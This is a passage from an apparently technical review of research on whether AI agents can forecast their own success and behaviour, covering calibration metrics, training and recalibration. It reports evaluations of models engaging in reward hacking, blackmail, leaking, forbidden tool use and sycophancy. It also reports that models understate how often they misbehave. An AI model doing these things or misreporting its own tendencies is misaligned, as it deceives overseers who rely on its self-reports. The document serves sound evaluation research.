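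Pooling the steps also affects the decomposition. Over all steps, the untrained agent's confidence averaged 47.5% against a success rate of 5.7%, and its Brier score was 0.250. UNC is only 0.054, so REL is at least 0.196, and miscalibration dominates on all three readings. Over the first three steps, where the success rate is 20.1%, the Brier score was 0.229 and UNC is 0.161. Miscalibration still dominates on the baseline reading, but we can't tell from these figures whether it does on the other two. The evidence for miscalibration looked stronger over all steps because long failures added many steps at which an unchanging forecast near 50% was badly wrong.

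### Separating tasks, attempts and steps

Hathidara computes AUROC in four ways to find out what the confidence reflects. The pooled version compares any successful step with any failed one. The between-task version replaces each confidence with the average for its task, so it measures only whether the agent knows which tasks it tends to solve. The within-task version compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. The last version compares attempts at the same task and the same step, which also removes the effect of the step number.

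The table gives results for the untrained agent, four versions trained on the live environment, and the step number alone in the untrained agent's runs.

| Comparison | Untrained | Trained | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all steps | 0.740 | 0.742–0.799 | 0.817 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 | 0.499 |
| Pooled, first step | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 | 0.5 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 | near 0.5 |
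| Within task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 | near 0.5 |
| Within task, all steps | 0.651 | 0.612–0.686 | 0.750 |
| Within task, same step | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 | 0.5 |

The untrained agent was already good at telling tasks apart within three steps. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, but its confidence did reflect something about how the attempt was going. Its same-step AUROC was 0.633, with a 95% interval from 0.565 to 0.715, which is above the 0.5 expected by chance.

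### Training on the outcome of the run

The training method is a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which samples several attempts at a task and rewards each one relative to the group's average. The attempts have to finish anyway, so their outcomes label every step at no extra cost. The reward for a step is

$$r=w_{\text{cal}}\left[1-(c-Y)^2\right]+w_{\varphi}\,\varphi(c)+0.2\,e$$

The first term is one minus the Brier loss. The middle term, $\varphi(c)=4c(1-c)$, discourages reported confidence near 0% or 100%. The last term rewards the agent for writing its confidence in the required format ($e$ is 1 if it does and 0 if not).

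Hathidara first trained the model on recorded runs from ALFWorld, the text game TextWorld and the simulated shop WebShop. The pooled AUROC of the model's confidence rose from 0.517 to 0.681 in ALFWorld, from 0.578 to 0.722 in TextWorld and from 0.462 to 0.850 in WebShop. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799 in the same order, beating the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld. After a statistical adjustment for those two quantities, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while the untrained confidence was close to chance.

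Some of the gain came from getting the model to state a confidence at all. In a WebShop test, the untrained model wrote a readable confidence in only 8% of cases, and the scoring counted every missing answer as 50%. Before training, the entropy of the model's token probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, also predicted success better than its stated confidence in all three environments, with AUROCs of 0.741, 0.667 and 0.806.

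Replacing the Brier term with each of five other rewards made little difference to AUROC on WebShop, which ranged from 0.820 to 0.882 across all six. One replacement was the absolute error, but AUROC can't show whether it made the model exaggerate.

The agent then practised in live ALFWorld for 120 rounds, each with four tasks and six attempts per task. Four versions of the reward differed in whether they weighted successes and failures equally and in how they kept the confidences spread out. A fifth agent, the control, received only the format reward.

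All four calibration rewards raised pooled AUROC over the first three steps, by 0.048 to 0.101. The control's increase of 0.019 was not statistically significant. Task success hardly changed. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% came from successful runs before training and 56% to 66% after. But AUROC within tasks, which Hathidara had chosen beforehand as the main test, did not improve detectably. The agents had learned to recognize hard tasks sooner. Before training, when the model's answers were generated without randomness, its reported confidence was exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks.

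The training method may explain this. When all six attempts at a task end the same way, the reward pushes the agent's confidence at every step, including the first, towards that outcome. The agent learns to distinguish between attempts at the same task only when their results are mixed.

Calibration improved much more than discrimination. ECE over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. But the success rate over all steps was only between 4.6% and 5.7%, so constant forecasts of the base rate would have had Brier scores in the same range. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement consists of learning the base rate.

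In the first three steps, each trained agent had a lower Brier score than it would have had by always forecasting its own success rate. The agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157, and the constant forecasts would have scored between 0.153 and 0.162. The improvement was between 0.005 and 0.019 per agent, so by this comparison miscalibration no longer outweighs resolution.

The middle term of the reward probably left some miscalibration behind. With the study's weights of 1 and 0.1, the expected reward for an agent with a true chance $p$ is highest at

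$$c=\frac{p+0.2}{1.4}$$

An agent that knows its run will fail therefore does best by reporting 14% confidence. The two versions with this term ended with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.115, compared with about 0.054 for the two that instead rewarded distance from the group's average confidence.

The evidence for other settings is weaker. Hathidara trained each live version only once. A 14-billion-parameter model's pooled AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, but the interval for the improvement includes zero. In TextWorld, the trained agent's AUROC for telling attempts apart in the first three steps rose by 0.070, but only to 0.506, and the control trained on format alone reached 0.517.

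### Ranges instead of probabilities

Some agents predict a quantity, such as the score their program will get, and state a range for it. For these predictions, the measure of calibration is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. A forecaster who gives 80% ranges should have a coverage of 80%. This target is called the nominal level, and coverage can't be judged without it.

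Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, describes an agent that writes programs to find recurring patterns in DNA. Before each new program, the agent must write down a range for the score it expects. It then sees the result and tries again, usually for 15 rounds or more. Smith built several versions of the agent to see which parts of the procedure helped, and five of them made predictions:

| Version of the agent | Coverage |
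|---|---|
| Full procedure | 49% |
| Full procedure with an enforced worksheet | 56% |
| Only an overall score as feedback | 59% |
| No running notes on what causes what | 61% |
| No comparison of predictions with results | 32% |

The prompt asked for a low and a high value, but Smith doesn't state what probability the range between them was meant to cover. If the agent meant 50% ranges, those from four of the five versions were about the right width or somewhat too wide. If it meant 90% ranges, those from all five were far too narrow.

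The direction of the misses is more informative, because a forecaster with properly centred ranges should miss above and below about equally often, whatever the nominal level. In four versions, most misses fell below the range, so the agent was too optimistic about its own programs. The worksheet version missed equally often on both sides.

Calibration did not improve during the runs, even though most versions had to compare each prediction with its result. The version without this comparison had by far the lowest coverage. The comparison might therefore help, but that version might also have stated narrower ranges, and Smith does not report the widths. Making predictions did not improve the work either, as a version that made none scored slightly higher than the full procedure.

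Smith concludes that agents cannot predict outcomes accurately even when they have the information to do so. The misses are evidence that this agent, which ran on a single model, GLM-4.7, was optimistic. Supporting the broader conclusion would require at least a nominal level, meaning how often the predictions were supposed to be right.

Coverage has the same weakness as ECE, because a forecaster can reach the target without knowing anything. It could give an enormous range four times out of five and an absurd one the fifth time, and its coverage would be 80%. A proper alternative is the interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the range. For a range from $l$ to $u$ with a nominal level of $1-\alpha$ and an outcome $y$, it is

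$$(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

A lower score is better. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the range misses the result. If a program scores 0.78, a range from 0.80 to 0.84 gets 0.24, which is its width of 0.04 plus a penalty of 0.20. A wider range from 0.76 to 0.86 includes the result, so it gets only its width of 0.10.

### Judging that a task can't be done, and stopping

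A mid-task forecast is of little use if the agent doesn't act on it. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) compare what an agent says about a task with what it does in *Agentic Self-Awareness*. They altered ordinary tasks so that nobody could properly complete them, for example by asking the agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs, and the retail part of τ²-bench, where the agent serves a shop's customers. The agent ran on GPT-5.5.

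In a separate call that did not affect the run, they asked for the probability that the task could properly be completed. The answer depends on the task and not on the agent, so it isn't a self-prediction. It can differ widely from the probability that the agent will succeed. If an agent says "100%" for 32 feasible tasks but solves only nine, its answers are all correct about feasibility but have a Brier score of 0.72 as forecasts of its own success.

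A stop counted as correct only if the agent identified the obstacle, did not invent a result, and itself abandoned the task for the right reason. In a first test on Terminal-Bench, the agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked tasks but stopped correctly in only 26. Some of the gap is due to the extra conditions, such as giving the right reason.

Chen and colleagues then searched for better harnesses (the prompts and control software around the model) without retraining it. One search rewarded only correct stops, and the other also rewarded solving feasible tasks. The table shows the results on 64 retail tasks, half of them blocked, that were not used in the search.

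| Harness | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Correct stops | Feasible tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.631 | 0.318 | 0.308 | 8 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Selected for stopping | 0.858 | 0.227 | 0.220 | 8 of 32 | 9 of 32 |
| Selected for both | 0.825 | 0.233 | 0.242 | 10 of 32 | 19 of 32 |

UNC is 0.25 here, so the initial harness's probabilities scored worse than a constant 50%, and those of the selected harnesses scored better. With only 64 tasks, the intervals are wide, but the improvements over the initial harness are statistically significant. The number of correct stops barely changed, and it did not increase with the harness selected for stopping. With that harness, the agent gave much better probabilities but solved ten fewer feasible tasks, although it never wrongly abandoned one.

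On Terminal-Bench, the mismatch was in the opposite direction. The search for both goals raised correct stops from 53% to 77% on the tasks it used, while AUROC on other tasks was 0.890 before the search and 0.880 after. This comparison is less direct than the retail one because the probabilities and the stops come from different tasks.

Better probabilities therefore don't guarantee better decisions, at least when the agent reports the probabilities in a separate call, as it did here and in Wang's *MIRROR* tests.

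### Does confidence follow the evidence?

Chen and colleagues' agents had the most trouble with obstacles that appeared only during the work. In the retail tasks outside the search, the agents did not stop properly in any of the 11 such cases under any of the three harnesses, even when the scoring did not require the right reason for stopping. This suggests that the agents failed to act on new evidence, but it does not show whether they noticed it.

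In the retail tasks used for the search, a single neutral request to reconsider led the agent to correct 58% of its wrong judgments about feasibility and reverse only 2.5% of its right ones. However, the agent could gather more information after the request, so the corrections may reflect new evidence as well as reconsideration of the evidence it already had.

In Smith's record, each prediction concerned a new program, and improvements became rarer as the runs went on. If the agent had ignored this, its calibration might have got worse, so the lack of change in calibration does not prove that it learned nothing.

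Hathidara's comparison of attempts at the same step is the best controlled of these tests, because neither the task nor the step number can explain a difference in confidence. AUROC measures whether confidence differed in the right direction, but not whether it differed by enough.

An agent that uses its evidence properly should expect its next reported confidence to equal its current one on average. Suppose an agent is about to run a test that it has a 75% chance of passing. If its confidence in completing the task would be 75% after a pass and 15% after a failure, it should report 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 15% = 60% now. To check this rule over many runs, the experimenter has to keep finished runs in the average, counting successes as 100% and failures as 0%. Among unfinished runs alone, average confidence should usually fall, because the successes keep dropping out.

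A more direct test would save the agent's state partway through a task and continue from it many times. Suppose an experimenter saves one state just after the agent's tests passed and another just after they failed, then runs 50 continuations from each. The agent succeeds in 40 of the first 50 and 10 of the second, so its confidence should be 80% in the first state and 20% in the second. If it reports 85% and 75%, its confidence differs by 10 points between the states instead of 60. Its AUROC is 0.80, the same as with the correct confidences, but its Brier score is 0.31 instead of 0.16. The whole difference in Brier score is miscalibration, even though the agent's mistake was to respond too weakly to the test results.

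## Experiments in which models predict their own behaviour

The evidence is mixed on how well models predict their own behaviour, though one might expect them to do this better than they predict success, because they don't have to judge whether their work is correct. After training, a model can predict features of its own next answer better than other models can. But its description of how it usually behaves fits other models almost as well as it fits the model itself.

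### Predicting a feature of the next answer

In *Looking Inward* (2025), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models to predict features of their answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, they showed a model an unfinished sentence and asked what the second character of its continuation would be. They also asked whether the model would produce an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. In a separate call, they gave it the prompt itself and checked what it did. They asked about a feature of the answer because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the hypothetical framing and respond to the prompt.

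Without training, the models did about as well as always giving the most common answer to each type of question would. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on six datasets left out of training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model trained to predict its own answers could improve by learning patterns in the examples that any model could learn. To check this, *Looking Inward* trained a different model on the same number and mix of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached only 31.8%. In the other direction, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted it with 36.6%. Each model was better than the other at predicting itself, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama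 stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. The advantage was much smaller for GPT-3.5, at 0.8 percentage points.

In the calibration test, the experimenters estimated probabilities from samples instead of asking the model for percentages. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled the model 20 times at temperature 1 and counted how often it gave each prediction and each actual answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time, so a calibrated model should also answer "a" 70% of the time when asked to predict that character.

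On a task of this kind, the mean absolute deviation between predicted and actual frequencies was 23.0 percentage points without training. Training on another model's behaviour lowered it only to 21.3, but training on the model's own behaviour lowered it to 8.7. This is surprising because the training examples contained only the model's answer at temperature 0, not how likely that answer was, so the model could not have copied the uncertainty in its predictions from them. On other features, the improvement was smaller for Llama than for GPT-4o. Like ECE, this measure can't be converted into REL, and it gives no information about RES.

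Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o, after it had learned to predict itself, on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. This training included no hypothetical questions. On prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If GPT-4o had been relying on a memorized self-description, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

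A model may predict a feature of its own answer by internally starting to produce the answer and then reading off the feature. For example, if asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might arrive at "Fuji" and report "u". This would explain why the models struggled to predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Training models to predict their own behaviour also brought no consistent improvement on tests of self-knowledge that were less similar to the training tasks.

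### Predicting a conclusion before reasoning

Models reach many decisions through a long chain of reasoning, which they can't complete in a single step. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict these conclusions. Each model reasoned about 196 ethical dilemmas with two options each and stated the probability that it would take each option. The experimenters averaged these probabilities over ten runs. In separate calls, the model predicted, without reasoning, what it would conclude after reasoning. For comparison, it also gave an immediate answer to the dilemma itself.

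The measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the divergence that belongs to the logarithmic score. If $p$ is the average probability of option A after reasoning and $q$ is the predicted one, it is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Suppose a model ends up giving option A a probability of 0.8. A prediction of 0.6 has a divergence of 0.09 from that final answer, and an immediate answer of 0.4 has a divergence of 0.33. The prediction is closer, so it contains information about the final answer that the immediate answer lacks.

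Naphade and colleagues found that GPT 5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned conclusions than its immediate answers were. They conclude that models have access to their long-term behaviour without acting it out, which I think is too strong. The model predicted a probability that it would later state, rather than an action. Asking for a prediction may also have made the model analyse the dilemma more carefully, which would bring its answer closer to the reasoned one even without self-knowledge. Their analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, is compatible with this explanation. When they asked it for a prediction, its attention (the weight it gives to each part of the text) was more spread out, and they conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

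Their comparison between models is better evidence of self-knowledge. Across four kinds of task, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. However, the experimenters kept only the 196 of 750 dilemmas on which three judge models strongly disagreed. Self-knowledge is more useful on these dilemmas, because an outside forecaster can't rely on what most models would do.

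### Predicting behaviour across many situations

Blandfort and Pawar studied tendencies instead of single answers and compared self-predictions with several alternatives. They ran nine evaluations on nine models, testing three of them (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 entries.

Besides giving way to pushback, breaking an airline's policy and lying under pressure, the evaluations cover:

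- demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole
- the use of forbidden tools under pressure, from a benchmark called PropensityBench
- reward hacking, in which the model picks an exam answer that it believes is wrong because it earns more points
- blackmail, leaking and letting somebody die, in scenarios from Anthropic
- transferring an airline customer to a human colleague
- accuracy on exam questions, for comparison

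Each evaluation has several conditions. In the pushback test, each condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. A forecasting method must predict the rate for every condition. Its score is the correlation between the forecast and measured rates, calculated separately for each entry and evaluation and then averaged. A constant forecast counts as a correlation of zero.

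Blandfort and Pawar estimated a noise ceiling for each of the 108 combinations of entry and evaluation. They dropped six combinations because at least half of the variation in the measured rates was probably noise, and nine because the model never took the action. They tuned their 15 methods on some of the conditions and scored them once on the others. Of the 13 expected results they had recorded in advance, nine held exactly and one held in part.

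The table compares six of the methods. The last two columns give the average absolute difference between the forecast and measured rates, and the average forecast minus the average measured rate.

| Forecast | Correlation | Median share of noise ceiling | Absolute error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.27 | −0.07 |
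| The model about itself, with the exact items | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.09 |
| The model about AI agents in general, with the exact items | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Other models about themselves, with the exact items, averaged | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.18 | −0.01 |

When models were given a description of the situation, their forecasts about themselves barely distinguished one condition from another. Seeing the exact questions or scenarios helped, but the models did just as well when they predicted the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general" (the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is not statistically significant). The average of other models' predictions about themselves forecast a model's behaviour better than its own prediction did.

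In a more direct test, Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's item-based predictions with the behaviour of every model. The average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. If the models had been reporting private knowledge of themselves, the correlation with their own behaviour should have been clearly higher.

Giving models a record of their past behaviour did not reveal any private knowledge of themselves either. Models that saw their own measured rates in other conditions predicted their behaviour with a correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, reached 0.28. In a further test, models gained no more from their own records than from those of other models.

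The average behaviour of other models had the highest correlation, but using it as a forecast requires running those models in the same situations first, and people often want forecasts for situations that nobody has tested. The correlation of 0.53 still shows that much of the variation was predictable, so some of the self-predictions' grouping loss was avoidable in principle.

### Was there anything private to know?

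If all models behave alike, even perfect self-knowledge adds nothing to knowledge of models in general. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour is specific to it:

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. If the correlation is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, the share is 0.56.

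The share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's policy. A failure of self-prediction is therefore more informative in the airline test. The correlation there was 0.01 when the model saw only a description and 0.11 when it saw the exact items. But the model saw only the start of each conversation, which can last many steps, so it may have failed partly because long interactions are hard to forecast. The share is also an upper limit on what the model could know, since it may be unable to report even a stable peculiarity.

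The larger models' self-reports were not clearly better than the smaller models'. On the four evaluations suitable for this comparison, their correlation was 0.02 higher (95% interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a small improvement with scale is still possible.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried predicting behaviour without self-description, by running each model on newly written scenarios similar to those in the test. This reached a correlation of only 0.14 overall, although it requires far more resources than asking. On the blackmail and leaking scenarios, however, it reached 0.56, compared with 0.19 for asking for a forecast from a description.

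### The flattering bias

Models understated how often they would misbehave. The self-reports they gave from a description were too low by an average of 19 percentage points across all the evaluations, and by 42 points on PropensityBench.

To see how much of this comes from models being asked about themselves, Blandfort and Pawar compared forecasts about "you" with forecasts about AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models' forecasts for themselves were 15 points lower when they were given a description, and 9 points lower when they were given the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, their forecasts for themselves were 7 points higher. The models therefore shift their forecasts for themselves in whichever direction makes them look better.

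The wording may change which question the model answers. Asking a model "Would you do this?" may lead it to state a policy, such as "I would not", which is then read as a forecast of 0%, while "How often would an AI agent do this?" prompts it to estimate a frequency. Blandfort and Pawar put both questions to the same models about the same items. In 27% of cases, the model answered 0% for itself but more than 0% for agents in general, and in 3% it did the reverse.

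A fuller description of the test can make a model underestimate its own reward hacking even more. When the prompt described reward hacking as picking a wrong answer for points, one Gemini model's average forecast that it would do this fell from 75% to 0%.

Asking a model about agents in general doesn't always give a more accurate estimate of how often it will behave a certain way than asking it about itself. On reward hacking, the self-reports from a description were 2 points too low, while the forecasts about agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all the evaluations, the forecasts about agents in general had a smaller bias but a slightly larger absolute error, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel when the bias is calculated.

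The 42-point average also excludes Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning and GPT-5.5 in both settings. These entries never used a forbidden tool in the PropensityBench conditions that counted, so there was no variation to predict, and a forecast of 0% was correct. If they are included with an error of zero, the average bias over all 12 entries falls to about 32 points.

### What correcting a denial can achieve

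On PropensityBench, the models denied that they would use the forbidden tool in nearly every condition alike. This produces a large bias and no discrimination at the same time. Suppose a model forecasts 0% in every situation but uses the tool in 42% of runs. Then

$$\text{REL}=0.42^2=0.176\qquad\text{RES}=0\qquad\text{UNC}=0.42\times0.58=0.244$$

The Brier score is 0.42. Recalibration would replace every 0% forecast with 42% and lower the score to 0.244. A constant forecast of the base rate gets the same score, and anyone with the record of past runs could have made that forecast without asking the model.

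If the model uses the tool 74% of the time in half of the situations and 10% of the time in the others, the recalibrated forecast is still 42% for both, so an operator can't tell where to take precautions. A perfect self-predictor would forecast 74% and 10% and score 0.141. The recalibrated forecast scores 0.102 worse. This difference is grouping loss, and no correction of the stated numbers can remove it, since they are all the same.

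In this example, miscalibration dominates on the baseline reading and on the self-knowledge reading, where 0.176 exceeds 0.102, but not on the majority reading. For a forecaster that always predicts 0%, REL is the square of the base rate $b$ and UNC − RES is $b(1-b)$, so miscalibration dominates on the majority reading only if the model takes the action more than half the time.

Asking models to compare situations can elicit information that their direct forecasts miss. Blandfort and Pawar described two situations and asked the model which one it would be more likely to act in. On PropensityBench, rankings built from these choices had a correlation of 0.21 with the measured rates, compared with zero for the direct forecasts. The rankings aren't probabilities, so converting them into forecasts would still require data on outcomes.

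In the pushback test, some models rated themselves steadiest in the subjects where they gave way most. When Blandfort and Pawar used other conditions to decide whether to reverse a model's answers, the correlation for comparisons between exact items rose from 0.23 to 0.35. Like the inverted agent's forecasts, such backwards answers may still have good resolution.

### Training changes the behaviour that the model predicts

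The obvious remedy is to train a model on a record of its own answers. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, using a large set of yes-or-no questions about what the model would do or prefer. They measured each model's tendency to say "yes" by comparing how often it affirmed a behaviour when the affirmative answer was "yes" with how often it did so when the affirmative answer was "no". This tendency differs between models, so predicting it requires knowledge of the particular model. Each training example showed several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 the model would answer with "yes", and the correct completion was the model's measured rate.

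The training also changed how the models answered. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 83% of a certain kind of question and learns to predict that rate, but the training also lowers the rate to 70%. Its forecast is then 13 percentage points too high. To detect this, Blandfort and Pawar measured the behaviour again after training, on 40 categories of question that the training had left out.

| Model | Correlation with own behaviour before training | Correlation with own new behaviour after training | Correlation with old behaviour after training | Average change in behaviour |
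|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models got better at predicting themselves. Gemma's behaviour barely changed, so its predictions fit both its old and new behaviour. Qwen's predictions fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar write that the predictions of Llama, whose behaviour changed most, also partly describe its old behaviour, but in the table they fit its new behaviour much better. This may be because training moved Llama's behaviour towards its predictions.

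Training can also make a model look more self-aware by making it more typical. On the test of demographic bias, Gemma's self-report correlation rose by 0.41 after training. But the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Gemma's behaviour, by 0.12, so Blandfort and Pawar count only the remaining 0.29 as knowledge specific to Gemma. The corresponding figures for the other three models were between 0.07 and 0.14. The gains did not carry over consistently to other evaluations.

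They also repeated Binder and colleagues' training. Llama's accuracy at predicting features of its next answer rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation of its self-reports about its general tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models also made large gains on single answers and changed little on tendencies. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because a model can learn to report something about the answer it is about to give without learning how often it gives in, lies or breaks rules across many situations.

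### When words and actions share a conversation

Models may match their actions to what they have just said about themselves. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 models and four tasks in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. Each model filled in a questionnaire about its attitudes and intentions towards a specific behaviour, then did a task that measured that behaviour. The task took place in the same conversation in one version of the experiment and in a new conversation, without the questionnaire, in the other.

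For each model, they varied the temperature, the random seed and the system prompt, and calculated the correlation between questionnaire scores and behaviour over about 54 runs. This tests whether a model acts on an intention more in the runs where it reports that intention more strongly, whereas Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model can predict in which situations it will misbehave.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
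|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the agreement between self-reports and behaviour disappeared once the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation. The self-reports were fairly stable between the two versions, with a correlation of 0.59, but the correlation for behaviour was −0.02. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour. After evaluating a particular way of acting in the questionnaire, the models tended to adopt it.

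Influence from the conversation can't explain the honesty result, which mostly held after the separation. It also can't explain the implicit bias result, where models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers in both versions. An operator who believed those reports would do worse than one who ignored them, but an operator who knew the relationship was reversed could use them.

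Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive average correlation in separate conversations, at 0.65 and 0.66. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent between conversations, but did not make their behaviour match those reports.

The models that Barkan and colleagues tested stated their probabilities and made their choices in the same reply, and the choices fitted the probabilities. The sycophancy result suggests that the two may not agree if a model states its probability in one conversation and acts in another. Experimenters who want to know how a forecast relates to the model's behaviour in later use should therefore test both arrangements.

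The questionnaire scores aren't probabilities, so a Brier score can't be computed from them. A model's strong agreement that it intends to resist pressure doesn't specify how often it will resist.

### From correlations to the Brier score

Correlation, bias and absolute error each constrain the parts of the Brier score, but they don't determine them. Let $s_p$ be the standard deviation of a model's forecasts, $s_\pi$ the standard deviation of its propensities, and $r$ the correlation between the two. If the average propensity rises in a straight line with the forecast, the parts are

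$$\text{REL}=(\bar p-\bar\pi)^2+(s_p-r\,s_\pi)^2$$

$$\text{RES}=r^2s_\pi^2\qquad\text{grouping loss}=(1-r^2)\,s_\pi^2$$

The first term of REL is the squared bias. The second is zero only if the standard deviation of the forecasts equals the standard deviation of the propensities multiplied by the correlation between the two. If that correlation is 0.24, the forecasts should vary about a quarter as much as the propensities.

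Suppose a model's propensities average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Two forecasters both have a correlation of 0.24 and a bias of −0.10, but one varies its forecasts much more than the other:

| Standard deviation of forecasts | REL | RES | Grouping loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.248 |
| 0.25 | 0.051 | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.288 |

Under the self-knowledge interpretation, miscalibration is the larger error only for the forecaster whose forecasts vary more. A study that reported only the correlation and the bias would show identical results for the two forecasters.

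The published bias of −0.19 means the average REL of the self-reports is at least 0.036. Their average correlation is close to zero, so their resolution is probably below 0.036, in which case miscalibration dominates on the baseline reading. With the exact items, the bias is −0.09 and the bound on REL falls to 0.008, which is too low to settle any of the three readings.

The correlations also limit what recalibration could achieve. For predictions with a correlation of 0.24, the best straight-line correction would account for about 6% of the variation in measured rates between conditions. The average behaviour of other models, which has a correlation of 0.53, would account for about 28%. These percentages are calculated as if the average correlation applied to every model and evaluation, and a nonlinear correction might do better.

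The absolute error combines miscalibration with grouping loss. An average absolute error of 0.25 means that the average squared error is at least 0.0625. The squared error includes bias, any excess variation in the forecasts, the model's failure to tell conditions apart and noise in the measured rates.

A full decomposition would separate these errors. Blandfort and Pawar have released their predictions and measurements, so anyone can calculate its components for each model and evaluation without rerunning the models.

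## Recalibration and training

Recalibration corrects an agent's stated probabilities using its past record. The operator compares past forecasts with their outcomes, fits a map from stated to corrected probabilities, and applies the map to new tasks. The map uses nothing about a new task except the probability the agent stated, so it can't supply information the agent lacked. If miscalibration is the agent's main fault, recalibration should remove most of its error, and the size of the drop in the Brier score on new tasks tests this.

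If the Brier score is read as a measure of self-knowledge, its fall after recalibration should be compared with the excess error, the part of the score above what a perfect self-predictor would get. In the worked example, where the agent says 0.9 or 0.6, the Brier score is 0.365 and the irreducible part is 0.14, so the excess is 0.225. Correcting the forecasts to 0.5 and 0.2 removes 0.16, or 71% of the excess. The remaining 0.065 is grouping loss.

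### Three correction maps

The simplest map shifts the log-odds. The odds of a probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the map adds a constant $b$ to their logarithm:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

Adding a constant $b$ to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^b$. Unlike subtracting a constant from the probabilities, this can't push them below zero.

In the worked example, a forecast of 0.9 has odds of 9 and a forecast of 0.6 has odds of 1.5. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the shift that makes the average corrected forecast equal the success rate of 0.35. Here it divides the odds by 7.74 ($b=-2.05$):

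$$0.9\to\frac{9/7.74}{1+9/7.74}=0.538\qquad 0.6\to\frac{1.5/7.74}{1+1.5/7.74}=0.162$$

The observed frequencies are 0.5 and 0.2, so each corrected forecast is off by 0.038. Correcting the forecasts with a single number removes 99% of the miscalibration, lowering REL from 0.16 to 0.0014 and the Brier score to 0.206.

The shift leaves a forecast of 100% unchanged because its odds are infinite. The operator therefore has to cap extreme forecasts before applying the shift, as with the logarithmic score.

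Platt scaling, which the computer scientist John Platt proposed for turning a classifier's raw scores into probabilities, adds a slope:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

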